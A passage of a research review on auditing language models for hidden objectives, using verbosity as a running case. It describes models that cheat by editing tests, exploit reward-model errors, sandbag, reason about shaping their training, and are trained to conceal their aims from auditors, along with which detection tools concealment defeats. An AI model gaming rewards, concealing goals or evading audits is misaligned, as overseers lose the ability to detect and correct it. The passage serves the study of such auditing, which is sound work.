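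Many other rewards would fit the same behaviour. Adding 10 points to every answer to the exercise question would leave the policy unchanged, and an auditor who didn't know β could not distinguish a reward gap of 0.5 at β = 2 from one of 0.05 at β = 20. Length and completeness are also as hard to separate here as in preference data. If the longer answers in a sample are always the more complete ones, a larger sample of the same kind would not separate them.

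*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to recover a language model's training reward from its outputs. The researchers trained small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, and the rewards they recovered predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy. However, the method learned by comparing non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the model before this training. The researchers had already sorted the examples by the quality they hoped to discover, so an ordinary toxicity classifier could have learned much the same thing. The experiment shows that such a reward can be fitted, but it is weak evidence that the method could find an unknown one.

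Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, compared models without sorting the answers first. For each prompt, they collected one answer from the trained model and four from the base policy. They then trained a separate network to give each answer a score R and pick out the trained model's answer, where the probability of picking answer i is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{4} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

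If all five answers have equal scores, each has a 20% chance. To do better, the network has to give higher scores to whatever distinguishes the trained model's answers. The method uses only the text of the answers, so an auditor could apply it without access to the original reward model or the training records. Outside auditors would still need the base policy, which developers of commercial models rarely release.

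Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and real rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, though the paper's introduction claims at least 0.89 in every case. When they trained new models on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the original trained models 46 to 49% of the time. The recovered rewards were therefore close enough to reproduce most of the effect of training.

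They also used a sparse autoencoder to split the recovered reward into features. In a test on length bias, they found 22 suspicious features in four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. This is more informative than a word count because a developer could discourage restatement while keeping useful detail. But the method found these features by checking which ones contributed unusually strongly to the reward on known examples of the problem. It needs about 100 to 500 such examples, so someone has to suspect verbosity first. In random pairs of one problem answer and one normal answer, these features scored the problem answer higher 88% of the time, compared with 79% for length alone.

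The formula for the recovered reward fits a difference between two policies whatever caused it, so Beigi and colleagues go too far when they describe that reward as the objective the model has internalised. If dividing by length in GRPO had made a model's answers longer, the recovered reward would favour length even if the training reward did not depend on it. A model with a fixed habit and a model with an aim would also yield the same recovered reward if their answers had the same probabilities. To tell them apart, a researcher could collect a model's answers under opposite beliefs about what graders prefer and infer a reward from each set. A preference for length that appeared in both rewards would point to a habit.

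### Whether trained models pursue reward

Researchers have long disputed whether reinforcement learning makes a model pursue reward at all. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it generally doesn't. On this view, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever in the network led to the rewarded action. An agent that earns reward by eating pizza may come to seek pizza without caring about the reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it also reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A habit of writing at length would not meet this standard, but a verbose chat model would meet it if it reliably gave useless answers whenever it believed they would score best.

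Turner added a note in 2023 that the argument concerns model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't learn a model of the environment to plan with. Much of RLHF uses these methods. The writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. The objection is clearly right about algorithms that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. It is harder to tell whether language models trained with policy gradients learn to plan in a similar way.

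A model that edits test files to cheat could have a narrow habit of doing so without any wider interest in reward. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by changing the tests. On short Python problems, gpt-oss-120b used comprehensions more often when it believed the grader liked them, and training widened this average gap from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Similar cheating can therefore accompany very different degrees of reward-seeking. However, the study's documents were about OpenAI's grader and may have seemed less relevant to Kimi, which comes from another developer.

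The o3 results are hard to reconcile with a strong claim that trained models won't pursue reward. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of graders changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This evidence fits well with a weaker version of Turner's claim, which is that reward need not become a model's goal. Neither result shows whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the measure of reward-seeking doesn't distinguish between the two.

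Newer reports describe models that reason about how training will change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports examples from transcripts of standard tests. Without prompting, the model sometimes considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals intact. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

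OpenAI reports similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes considered this effect but went ahead anyway. In some cases it asked for its outputs to be excluded from training or given a negative reward. A model that aimed only for a high score would have no obvious reason to ask for a low one. In those cases the model apparently treated reward as something that would change it, which is close to Turner's description of reward.

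Reasoning like this shows that a model can take training into account, but it does not explain why chat answers are long. The closest evidence is that OpenAI's model sometimes added warnings or disclosures with training in mind, which would make its outputs somewhat longer. But a model that reasons about training in a difficult test may still give a long answer to a question about exercise purely out of habit. To connect this reasoning to length, a researcher would need to show that the length of the model's ordinary answers changes with what it predicts training will reinforce.

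## What can be learned by asking the model

When a user asks a chat model "Why was that answer so long?", the model might reply that chatbots learn to be thorough because people rate thorough answers highly. This explanation could be true, but the model could have learned it from the many articles about chatbots in its pretraining data, without any information about why its own answer was long. RLHF also favours explanations that raters like, and results from Palod and colleagues suggest that people can find an explanation helpful even if it doesn't describe what produced the answer.

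### Self-descriptions are mostly generic

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. One measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each academic subject. Across all nine, the models' predictions correlated only weakly with their actual rates, at 0.04 on average. Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But the correlation with a model's actual rates was higher when it was asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28), and higher still when other models' answers about themselves were averaged (0.35). The useful information in these answers was therefore mostly about AI assistants as a group. For harmful behaviours, the models also predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

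These correlations compare different situations for the same model, so they can't show whether an unusually wordy model describes itself as wordy. Contreras (2026) compared models with each other in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Each model rated statements about its own tendencies, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and 151 people rated a sample of the models' answers. The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity correlated at 0.35 with how often a model offered further help, but at only 0.12 with the number of words it wrote. So a model that calls itself wordy may add more offers at the end of its answers, but its description is a poor guide to their length. *Evaluating Alignment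 of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly across 25 models.

Models can misjudge individual answers too. In *LIFEBench* (2025), models wrote to a requested length and then estimated how many words they had written. Their estimates were closer to the requested length than their answers were. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that its code would call certain built-in functions at 92%. The code called them in one of five attempts. Training three open models on such questions improved their predictions, but the models were not consistently better at predicting themselves than at predicting each other.

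### Changing a behaviour without telling the model

A model's self-report is more informative if it would change when what it describes changes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls this grounding. To test for it, researchers can train a tendency into a model using only examples of it, then ask the model to describe the tendency. General knowledge about chatbots would not reveal what that model had learned.

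*Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known experiments of this kind. From examples, one model learned to choose risky lotteries over safe ones, another learned to write insecure code, and a third learned to steer a user into saying a particular word. None of the training examples described the behaviour it taught. When researchers asked the first model how it decided between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

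Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments on open models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each behaviour into an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. This table shows how often the models described themselves correctly:

| Behaviour in the examples | Example of a question | Adapter on every layer | Smallest adapter, on the best single layer |
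|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky lotteries | Which do you prefer, risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Is the code you write vulnerable? | 82% | 85% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | The same question | 68% | 56% |

Some of these questions have only two answers, so a model could often guess correctly. But the reports were specific to what each model had learned. When the researchers applied the internal change from the risk training to questions about code, only 18 to 22% of answers described insecure code.

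In the same experiments, adding one fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of the effect. A simple explanation might be that this addition just makes risk-related words more likely, both when the model picks a lottery and when it describes itself. The self-description would still be correct, but this mechanism may not work for verbosity, because a long answer about exercise doesn't make the word "long" more likely.

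There is some evidence that models can describe a learned preference for length. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers taught a model new words for concepts such as long text and flattery, then gave it a questionnaire about them. Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the model's answers about the long-text word into a description of an "exceptionally extensive, verbose" response, so some of that wording may be Gemini's. It is also easier for a model to explain what a word means than to notice a habit that no word triggers.

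In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested more precise reports. They trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, for example between two hotels for Prometheus. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as noise and room size, and the training data contained only the choices. They estimated the weights from the model's choices, asked the model what weights it had used, and calculated the correlation between the estimated and reported weights.

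Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had therefore learned the preferences well before it could describe them. Models of 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, so they tended to describe the opposite of what they did. A model's failure to mention a tendency is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

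An accurate report could still be a lucky guess, so Atkinson and colleagues also checked whether the model used the same adapter weights to choose and to report. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the average overlap was 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. Some models with inaccurate reports scored higher than some with accurate ones, so researchers can't yet use the measure to decide whether to believe a particular model.

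This design would work well for studying verbosity. A researcher could fine-tune several copies of a chat model on answers of different lengths, without ever mentioning length, and then ask each copy how long its answers usually are. If all the copies gave similar replies, there would be little reason to trust the original model's description of its own verbosity.

### Training models to describe themselves

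If a model has information about its tendencies but rarely reports it, further training might draw that information out. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, do this in five steps:

1. Fine-tune about 600 copies of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as bringing up tidal pools in any context or playing down fire risks.
2. Write a first-person description of each copy's behaviour.
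3. Train a single adapter that makes each copy give its own description when asked about unusual behaviour.
4. Attach the adapter to copies it has not seen, score their reports for accuracy, and train it to prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones.
5. Attach the finished adapter to a new copy with an unknown behaviour, and ask.

The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours that they were trained not to confess. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time when it could use the adapter, and 53% of the time with the next-best tool. The investigator could make ten guesses per model, so these figures overstate how often its top guess was right.

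The advantage over plain questioning was much larger. In a separate experiment on Qwen3 models, with new behaviours from the same categories as the training behaviours, models without an adapter described their behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time. With an adapter, the rate rose to 38% for the smallest model and 77% for the largest, which had 14 billion parameters.

Another test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. It reported 2 of its 52 behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. It never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores. Even a good list of a model's habits may therefore leave out an aim that connects them.

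False reports are the method's main weakness. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapter learned to describe, the adapter often makes it report one anyway. For example, 33% of reports from two models that deliberately underperformed on tests mentioned deliberate underperformance or something similar, but so did 15.8% of reports from models that did not underperform deliberately. If one model in ten underperformed deliberately and these rates applied generally, only about 19% of the reports mentioning it would come from models that did it.

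The method also works less well for behaviours that were already in the original model, as ordinary verbosity would be. Shenoy and colleagues planted two behaviours either before or after training the adapter. The behaviours were mentioned in 22% and 26% of reports when planted afterwards, but in only 8% and 10% when planted before. Even those lower rates were better than plain questioning, which had never revealed either behaviour.

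### An adapter for each model

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a new adapter for each model they audit, using that model's fine-tuning data. As Fein and colleagues did for verbosity, they find a direction in the model's internal activity by comparing averages, in this case between prompts from the fine-tuning data and ordinary prompts. This direction should represent what the model learned from fine-tuning. They then train the adapter to keep the direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. A second direction discourages the model from performing a learned behaviour, such as replying in French, when it should describe that behaviour in English.

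In tests on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, the new method produced a correct description for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for an introspection adapter, and cut false claims from 59% of all responses to 29%. A question counted as a success if any of five responses was correct. If each response independently had a 20% chance of being correct, 67% of questions would count as successes, so an auditor may still have to pick out the true report from several wrong ones.

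The method uses the fine-tuning data, so the adapter might just be summarising it. To check this, Kutsyk and Zieliński audited one model at several stages of learning to switch into French in response to a trigger. Correct descriptions appeared for at most 8% of questions before the model had properly learned to switch, and for more than half afterwards. The data came from the same training run each time, so the reports evidently depended on what the model had learned.

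One of the eight versions had no planted behaviour and was trained only on ordinary answers written by people. The researchers counted a report as correct if the model said it gave exceptionally thorough answers. It said this for 55% of questions without an adapter, 72% with the new method and 36% with the introspection adapter. Of these tests, this one is the closest to a test for verbosity, but the result is weak evidence of self-knowledge because almost any chatbot might call itself thorough. The evidence would be stronger if a copy trained to be brief made the claim much less often.

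### Changes that nobody planted

A tendency like verbosity usually arises as a side effect of training, so planted behaviours may make self-reports look better than they would in practice. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from the public site Hugging Face, whose makers had trained them for many different purposes. They measured whether fine-tuning had made each model more or less willing to comply with harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. They then asked each model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither. These are the percentages of correct answers for models that the adapters had not seen in training:

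| Method | Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | Gemma 3 12B, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma 3 12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Always give the commonest answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Ask the model | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Classifier that reads internal activity | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Introspection adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
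| Adapter that processes the fine-tuning change separately | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

Plain questioning scored below random guessing in all four columns. A score as low as 12.9% suggests that the models favoured a wrong answer or gave replies that matched none of the options.

The adapters did much better than plain questioning, but on new categories the standard adapter was less accurate than always giving the most common answer. Accuracy is somewhat unfair to the adapters, because this baseline never detects the rarer changes. On a measure that gives the three answers equal weight, the standard adapter scored 61 for Qwen on familiar categories, compared with 26 for the baseline. The classifier was also competitive throughout, so the adapters' main advantage is that they can describe a change in words. Only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the final test group, so small differences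 between methods are unreliable.

The same design could test verbosity. Researchers could measure how much fine-tuning had changed the length of each public model's answers, then ask the model whether it had become wordier. They would not need to plant a behavior, and word counts are easier to check than harmfulness.

### What written reasoning leaves out

The text that reasoning models write before they answer might be a better guide to what influenced the answer than an explanation requested afterwards. A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, finds the cases where the hint changes the answer, and checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same idea to define a faithful explanation as one that mentions a change to the prompt if and only if that change altered the decision.

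Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged an influential hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Earlier work that Young cites found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. When Young earlier classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

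A model's final answer often leaves out influences that its reasoning mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, while the reverse happened in only 0.5%. A keyword can appear without the model admitting that the hint mattered, so these figures may overstate how much even the reasoning discloses. A model may find it even harder to acknowledge a learned preference for long answers, because nothing in the prompt refers to it.

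*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences that nobody had inserted as hints. Seven models judged applications for jobs, loans and university places, and the researchers changed one attribute of an application at a time. They reported an attribute if it significantly shifted a model's decisions but the model cited it in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed. These included English proficiency and formal writing. The effects were often small. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and cited religion in 12.4% of the changed decisions.

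The same method could test AI raters. A researcher could give a rater counterfactual pairs that differ only in length or formality and then check whether its stated reasons mention the feature that changed its choice.

Written reasoning can still affect the answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) found that about three quarters of the steps affected the answer in small Qwen3 models, although the tasks were simple lookups. But a step can affect the answer without showing why the model wrote it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards and wrote down an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4, but the text looked like an ordinary calculation.

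### Using a self-report as evidence

Researchers have to ask a model about an incentive before they can call it hidden, and the wording of the question can affect the answer. Contreras found that models' rankings based on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings based on short scenarios about the same tendencies. One reply is therefore not enough to show that a model doesn't mention its verbosity when asked, and researchers should ask in several ways, including with questions that don't suggest an answer.

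A model's replies can also suggest features to measure. If a model says that it likes to end with an offer of further help, a researcher can count such endings and test whether a reward model scores replies higher for having them. In preliminary trials by Zeng and colleagues, self-reports supplied useful hypotheses of this kind, but the benefits were small and depended on the task.

A model's self-report can't establish the incentive, because even an accurate report describes what the model does, not what the reward favours. It also can't distinguish a habit from an aim, since a model could have learned to output "I write at length to be helpful" along with the habit of writing at length.

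## How to search for an objective the model does not admit

Each of the earlier tests checks a specific suspicion, for example that a model writes at length to please its graders. An auditor may have no suspicion, or may have noticed twenty strange habits without knowing that they share a cause. To test whether an auditor can still find a hidden objective in these cases, researchers plant one in a model, train the model not to admit it, and see whether people or programs that haven't been told the objective can identify it.

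### A model that tries to please reward models

The best-known planted objective is an aim to score well with reward models. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, invented 52 errors that reward models might make. In their fiction, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They also favour Python code whose variable names break the language's conventions, and poems followed by extra rhymes about the poem. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three stages:

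1. Another Claude model wrote about 520,000 documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered these errors. The documents stressed that users don't share the reward models' tastes. After training on them, Haiku gave the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about this world an average probability of 90%, up from 42%.
2. The researchers told the new model to maximise its reward-model score and to plan each answer in a private scratchpad. They deleted the instruction and the scratchpad, then fine-tuned the model on the answers. They left out every answer to which any of five chosen errors could have applied, so the model saw no examples of exploiting those five.
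3. In 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the model earned points for exploiting the other 47 errors and a large penalty for mentioning reward-model errors. A quarter of the prompts tried to make it confess.

The third stage was necessary because the model had been fairly open about its objective. When the researchers asked why it gave variables such odd names, it cited reward models in 23% of its answers. On new prompts designed to extract a confession, the rate of such answers fell from 39% before the third stage to 3% after it.

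This table shows how often the model exploited an error when it had the chance. The original rates are above zero because, for example, some recipes need chocolate.

| Stage | The 47 errors in its training | The five held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

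The second column rose by more than the first, although no training example rewarded the five behaviours in it. Their only connection to the other 47 is the belief that reward models like them all. If the model had learned only a set of separate habits, only the first column would have risen.

Marks and colleagues also tested whether the model had instead learned to act out anything it read about. They gave it several news articles and a question about one of them. A different article described a new quirk, such as favouring needless blocks of code, and attributed it either to reward models or to another group, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The original model adopted the quirk about equally often in both cases, but the fully trained model adopted it more often when it was attributed to reward models. In a separate run without the documents, the model generalised much less.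 The fully trained model's behaviour therefore depended on what it believed about reward models, which is good evidence of an aim.

The model's objective was not especially strong, since the model passed up more than half of its chances to exploit the held-out errors. It still fits the definition used by Marks and colleagues, in which a model has an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing it in many settings, including new ones, even if the model also has conflicting objectives. They chose to train this objective into the model because they think it could also arise without anyone planting it. For example, a chat model that has read that reward models favour long answers could learn to try to satisfy that preference, and not just to write at length.

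### Four teams look for the secret

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. To succeed, a team had to explain why the model added rhymes about the poem and list more than 90% of the other errors it exploited. The rhymes were one of the five held-out behaviours, so the fine-tuning data contained no examples of them.

Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, including 4.5 million passages of pretraining text. One in 10,000 of those passages came from the invented documents. The fourth team could only prompt the model.

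| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours until discovery | Total person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Odd answers, then a sparse autoencoder feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Secrets in the model's answers, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Never found it | 14+ | 70+ |

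One researcher made Team 1's discovery by giving the model a sentence describing an AI assistant with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking at which internal features became active. After examining almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was most active on the documents about reward-model errors. Once a team had found those documents, it could easily get the full list of errors by reading more of them or by asking the model.

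Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answer to look like a private plan in which the model reminded itself not to mention something, then had the model continue it. Among hundreds of continuations, some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those words when it found the documents by luck, while searching for a character's name from another training example. The search worked because the model that wrote the documents tended to reuse names.

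Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but it couldn't rule out that someone had trained in each quirk separately. The model would describe the Oxford study and list all 52 errors to anyone who asked about the study by name, so Team 4 had enough access to solve the problem, but it never thought to ask that question.

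*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, concludes that access to the training data "proved crucial". That is plausible, but the game doesn't isolate the effect of data, because Team 4 consisted of outside researchers, while the other teams were Anthropic staff, some of whom had built the tools they used. Access to data didn't guarantee success either. Before the game, another Anthropic researcher with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 tried a prototype of the model and failed to find the objective in nine hours.

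### What each technique contributed

After the game, Marks and colleagues compared eight techniques. They already knew the answer, so a blind auditor might not have tried some of the searches that succeeded.

Anthropic illustrates the use of sparse autoencoders with the example of a model that puts chocolate in an omelette recipe. At each word, the autoencoder represents the model's internal activity as a short list of active features out of about a million. An auditor finds out what a feature means by reading the training passages on which it is most active. Many of the features active during the recipe concern cooking, but a few are most active on passages about reward-model errors. In a similar case, the model answered a question about wedding rings and added gold's atomic number, another of its quirks. The telltale feature ranked 18th by total activity, so an auditor who checked a few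 dozen features would have found it.

Anthropic also reports that it switched such features on and off and found that they caused the chocolate to appear. But in the full paper, strengthening the feature made the behaviour less likely for some quirks, and Marks and colleagues did not yet know why. The features are evidently related to the behaviour, but their exact role is unclear.

Team 1 may have succeeded because its sentence resembled the invented documents, and not because the autoencoder had uncovered a secret. The researchers searched the training data for that sentence using semantic search, in which a small separate model finds passages close in meaning to a query. One of the invented documents was the 20th result, even though this search does not use the model under audit. However, a semantic search for the omelette recipe finds only other recipes, while the autoencoder still leads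 to reward models. The autoencoder is therefore most useful when an auditor has an odd answer but no idea what caused it.

Another technique doesn't require finding an odd answer first. The researchers looked at the model's activity at the marker that opens its turn, before it had written anything. In 100 ordinary chats, 83 features were active there more than 90% of the time, and two of them were about reward-model errors. An auditor could read through 83 features in an afternoon, which would make this a good first check on a verbose model. But the researchers looked there only after noticing that one of the features was often active at that point, so the method still needs a test on a model whose hidden objective they don't know.

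Other techniques try to get the secret out in text:

| Technique | Outputs that gave away relevant information |
|---|---|
| Begin the answer with a private plan | 11% mentioned RLHF or reward models |
| Have the model continue a description of the assistant, outside the chat format | 11.4% |
| Give the model no prompt at all | 2.4% |
| Have the model write the user's messages too | 1.2% |
| Add random noise to its internal activity | Under 1% |

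The second and fourth techniques rely on the fact that the researchers had trained only the model's assistant character to keep the secret. Other characters the model writes as, such as an author describing the assistant or a user talking to it, might know the secret and be less reluctant to reveal it. The 2.4% for an empty prompt is a reason to be cautious about all these figures. Marks and colleagues had recently trained the model on half a million documents about the secret, and it sometimes repeats that text even when nobody asks a question. A model that picked up an aim during ordinary RLHF may have no such text to repeat.

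### A copy that kept the secret better

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, used the same documents to build a public version from Llama 3.3 70B. They used direct preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. This method trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The new model also learned to exploit errors left out of its later training.

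A version that only imitated high-scoring answers generalised less well. This difference may depend on the base model or the choice of examples, because in the original study imitation alone raised the use of held-out errors from 20% to 34%. If the difference holds more widely, it might mean that a model learns an aim from comparing answers but only habits from imitating them, which would matter for RLHF.

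After training to conceal its objective, the Llama model almost never revealed it, even when the AI questioner had been told what it was. Having the model write the user's messages, which had worked 1.2% of the time on Haiku, and having it continue a description of the assistant, which had worked 11.4% of the time, now revealed almost nothing. Marks and colleagues, who had cut their concealment training short for technical reasons, had predicted that longer training might have this effect. Techniques that depend on a model's lapses are therefore a poor basis for confidence in a model that might conceal things well.

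A sparse autoencoder still found a feature that several quirks shared, although this autoencoder had never been trained on the documents. The feature was among the 20 most active at the start of the model's turn, and it was also active when the model quoted a country's population, wrote needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. It was active on the documents about the Oxford study too. We would expect such unrelated quirks to share a feature if they served a single aim. However, in the original Llama model the same feature is active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor might have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this with a blind game.

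### An automated investigator and 56 models

Auditing games with human teams are slow, and nobody can play the same one twice. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They trained each of 14 behaviours into four copies of Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattery, growing steadily more peppy during a conversation, deferring to users who are wrong, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two copies learned it from 3,000 example conversations mixed with ordinary ones, and two from 40,000 documents describing tests in which a fictional model showed the behaviour.

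The researchers then trained every copy not to confess. In each pair, one copy only imitated answers that kept the secret. The other also learned from confessions labelled as bad answers, using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). According to Sheshadri and colleagues' blog post about the benchmark, KTO reduced the confession rate from about 51% of tests to about 2% in copies trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% in copies trained on examples.

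The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. These are some of the results, averaged over 16 runs on each model:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text continuation outside the chat format, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, automated | 53.2% |
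| Beginning the model's answer, automated | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best of these scores is close to the 59% that Shenoy and colleagues reported for their introspection adapter on the same benchmark.

How the behaviour got into the model affected the investigator's success at least as much as the choice of tool did. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on copies that learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On copies that learned from examples and had the stronger concealment training, KTO, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Automated text continuation found the behaviour in 83 to 87% of runs on the document-trained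 copies. It averaged 58% overall, so its rate on the example-trained copies was only about 31%. Much of its success therefore probably comes from getting a model to repeat training documents about itself.

Tools that read internal activity, such as sparse autoencoders, raised average success on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on copies that learned from examples and had the weaker concealment training, and they slightly reduced success on both KTO groups. They could still help with particular models. With chat alone, the investigator discovered one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw active features about AI governance, asked about specific laws, and succeeded in 8 of 16. Two of the automated text techniques reached 15 of 16 on the same model.

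### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce the right evidence when they tested it alone and still not help the investigator. Often the investigator didn't use the tool, as in two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation without automation. When the investigator could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The automated versions worked better mostly because they use another model to produce many varied prompts.

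Other tools misled the investigator. Changing the model's activity to make it more honest often made it claim faults it didn't have. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so after reading its reports, the investigator spent time on ideas such as self-preservation and put far fewer of its own questions to the model.

The investigator could also find the evidence but misinterpret it. Petri's reports on the increasingly peppy model described its rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigator called it sycophancy. Someone auditing a verbose chat model could similarly treat long answers, praise for the question and offers of further help as one trait when they have separate causes.

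AuditBench also requires less than the human game did, because the investigator only has to name a behaviour, whereas Marks and colleagues' teams had to name its cause. For traits that appear in most answers, such as flattery, naming the behaviour was easy even without extra tools. Verbosity would probably be just as easy to name, and an investigator that reported "this model writes too much" would earn full marks without explaining why. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, and the investigator is told to find it. The success rates therefore don't show how often the investigator would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none.

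### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the model from before a training stage can compare it with the model from after, and anything that stage added must be somewhere in the difference. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) uses AuditBench to test two ways of searching this difference.

The first compares weights. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Subtracting an old matrix from the new one gives a matrix of changes, which a standard calculation splits into simple patterns in order of strength:

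$$W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} = s_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + s_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots, \qquad s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots$$

Each pair of number lists, u and v, defines one pattern, and s is its strength. The method keeps only the first pattern, which is the strongest. If training planted one behaviour, this pattern may contain most of it, with less of the incidental change that hides it.

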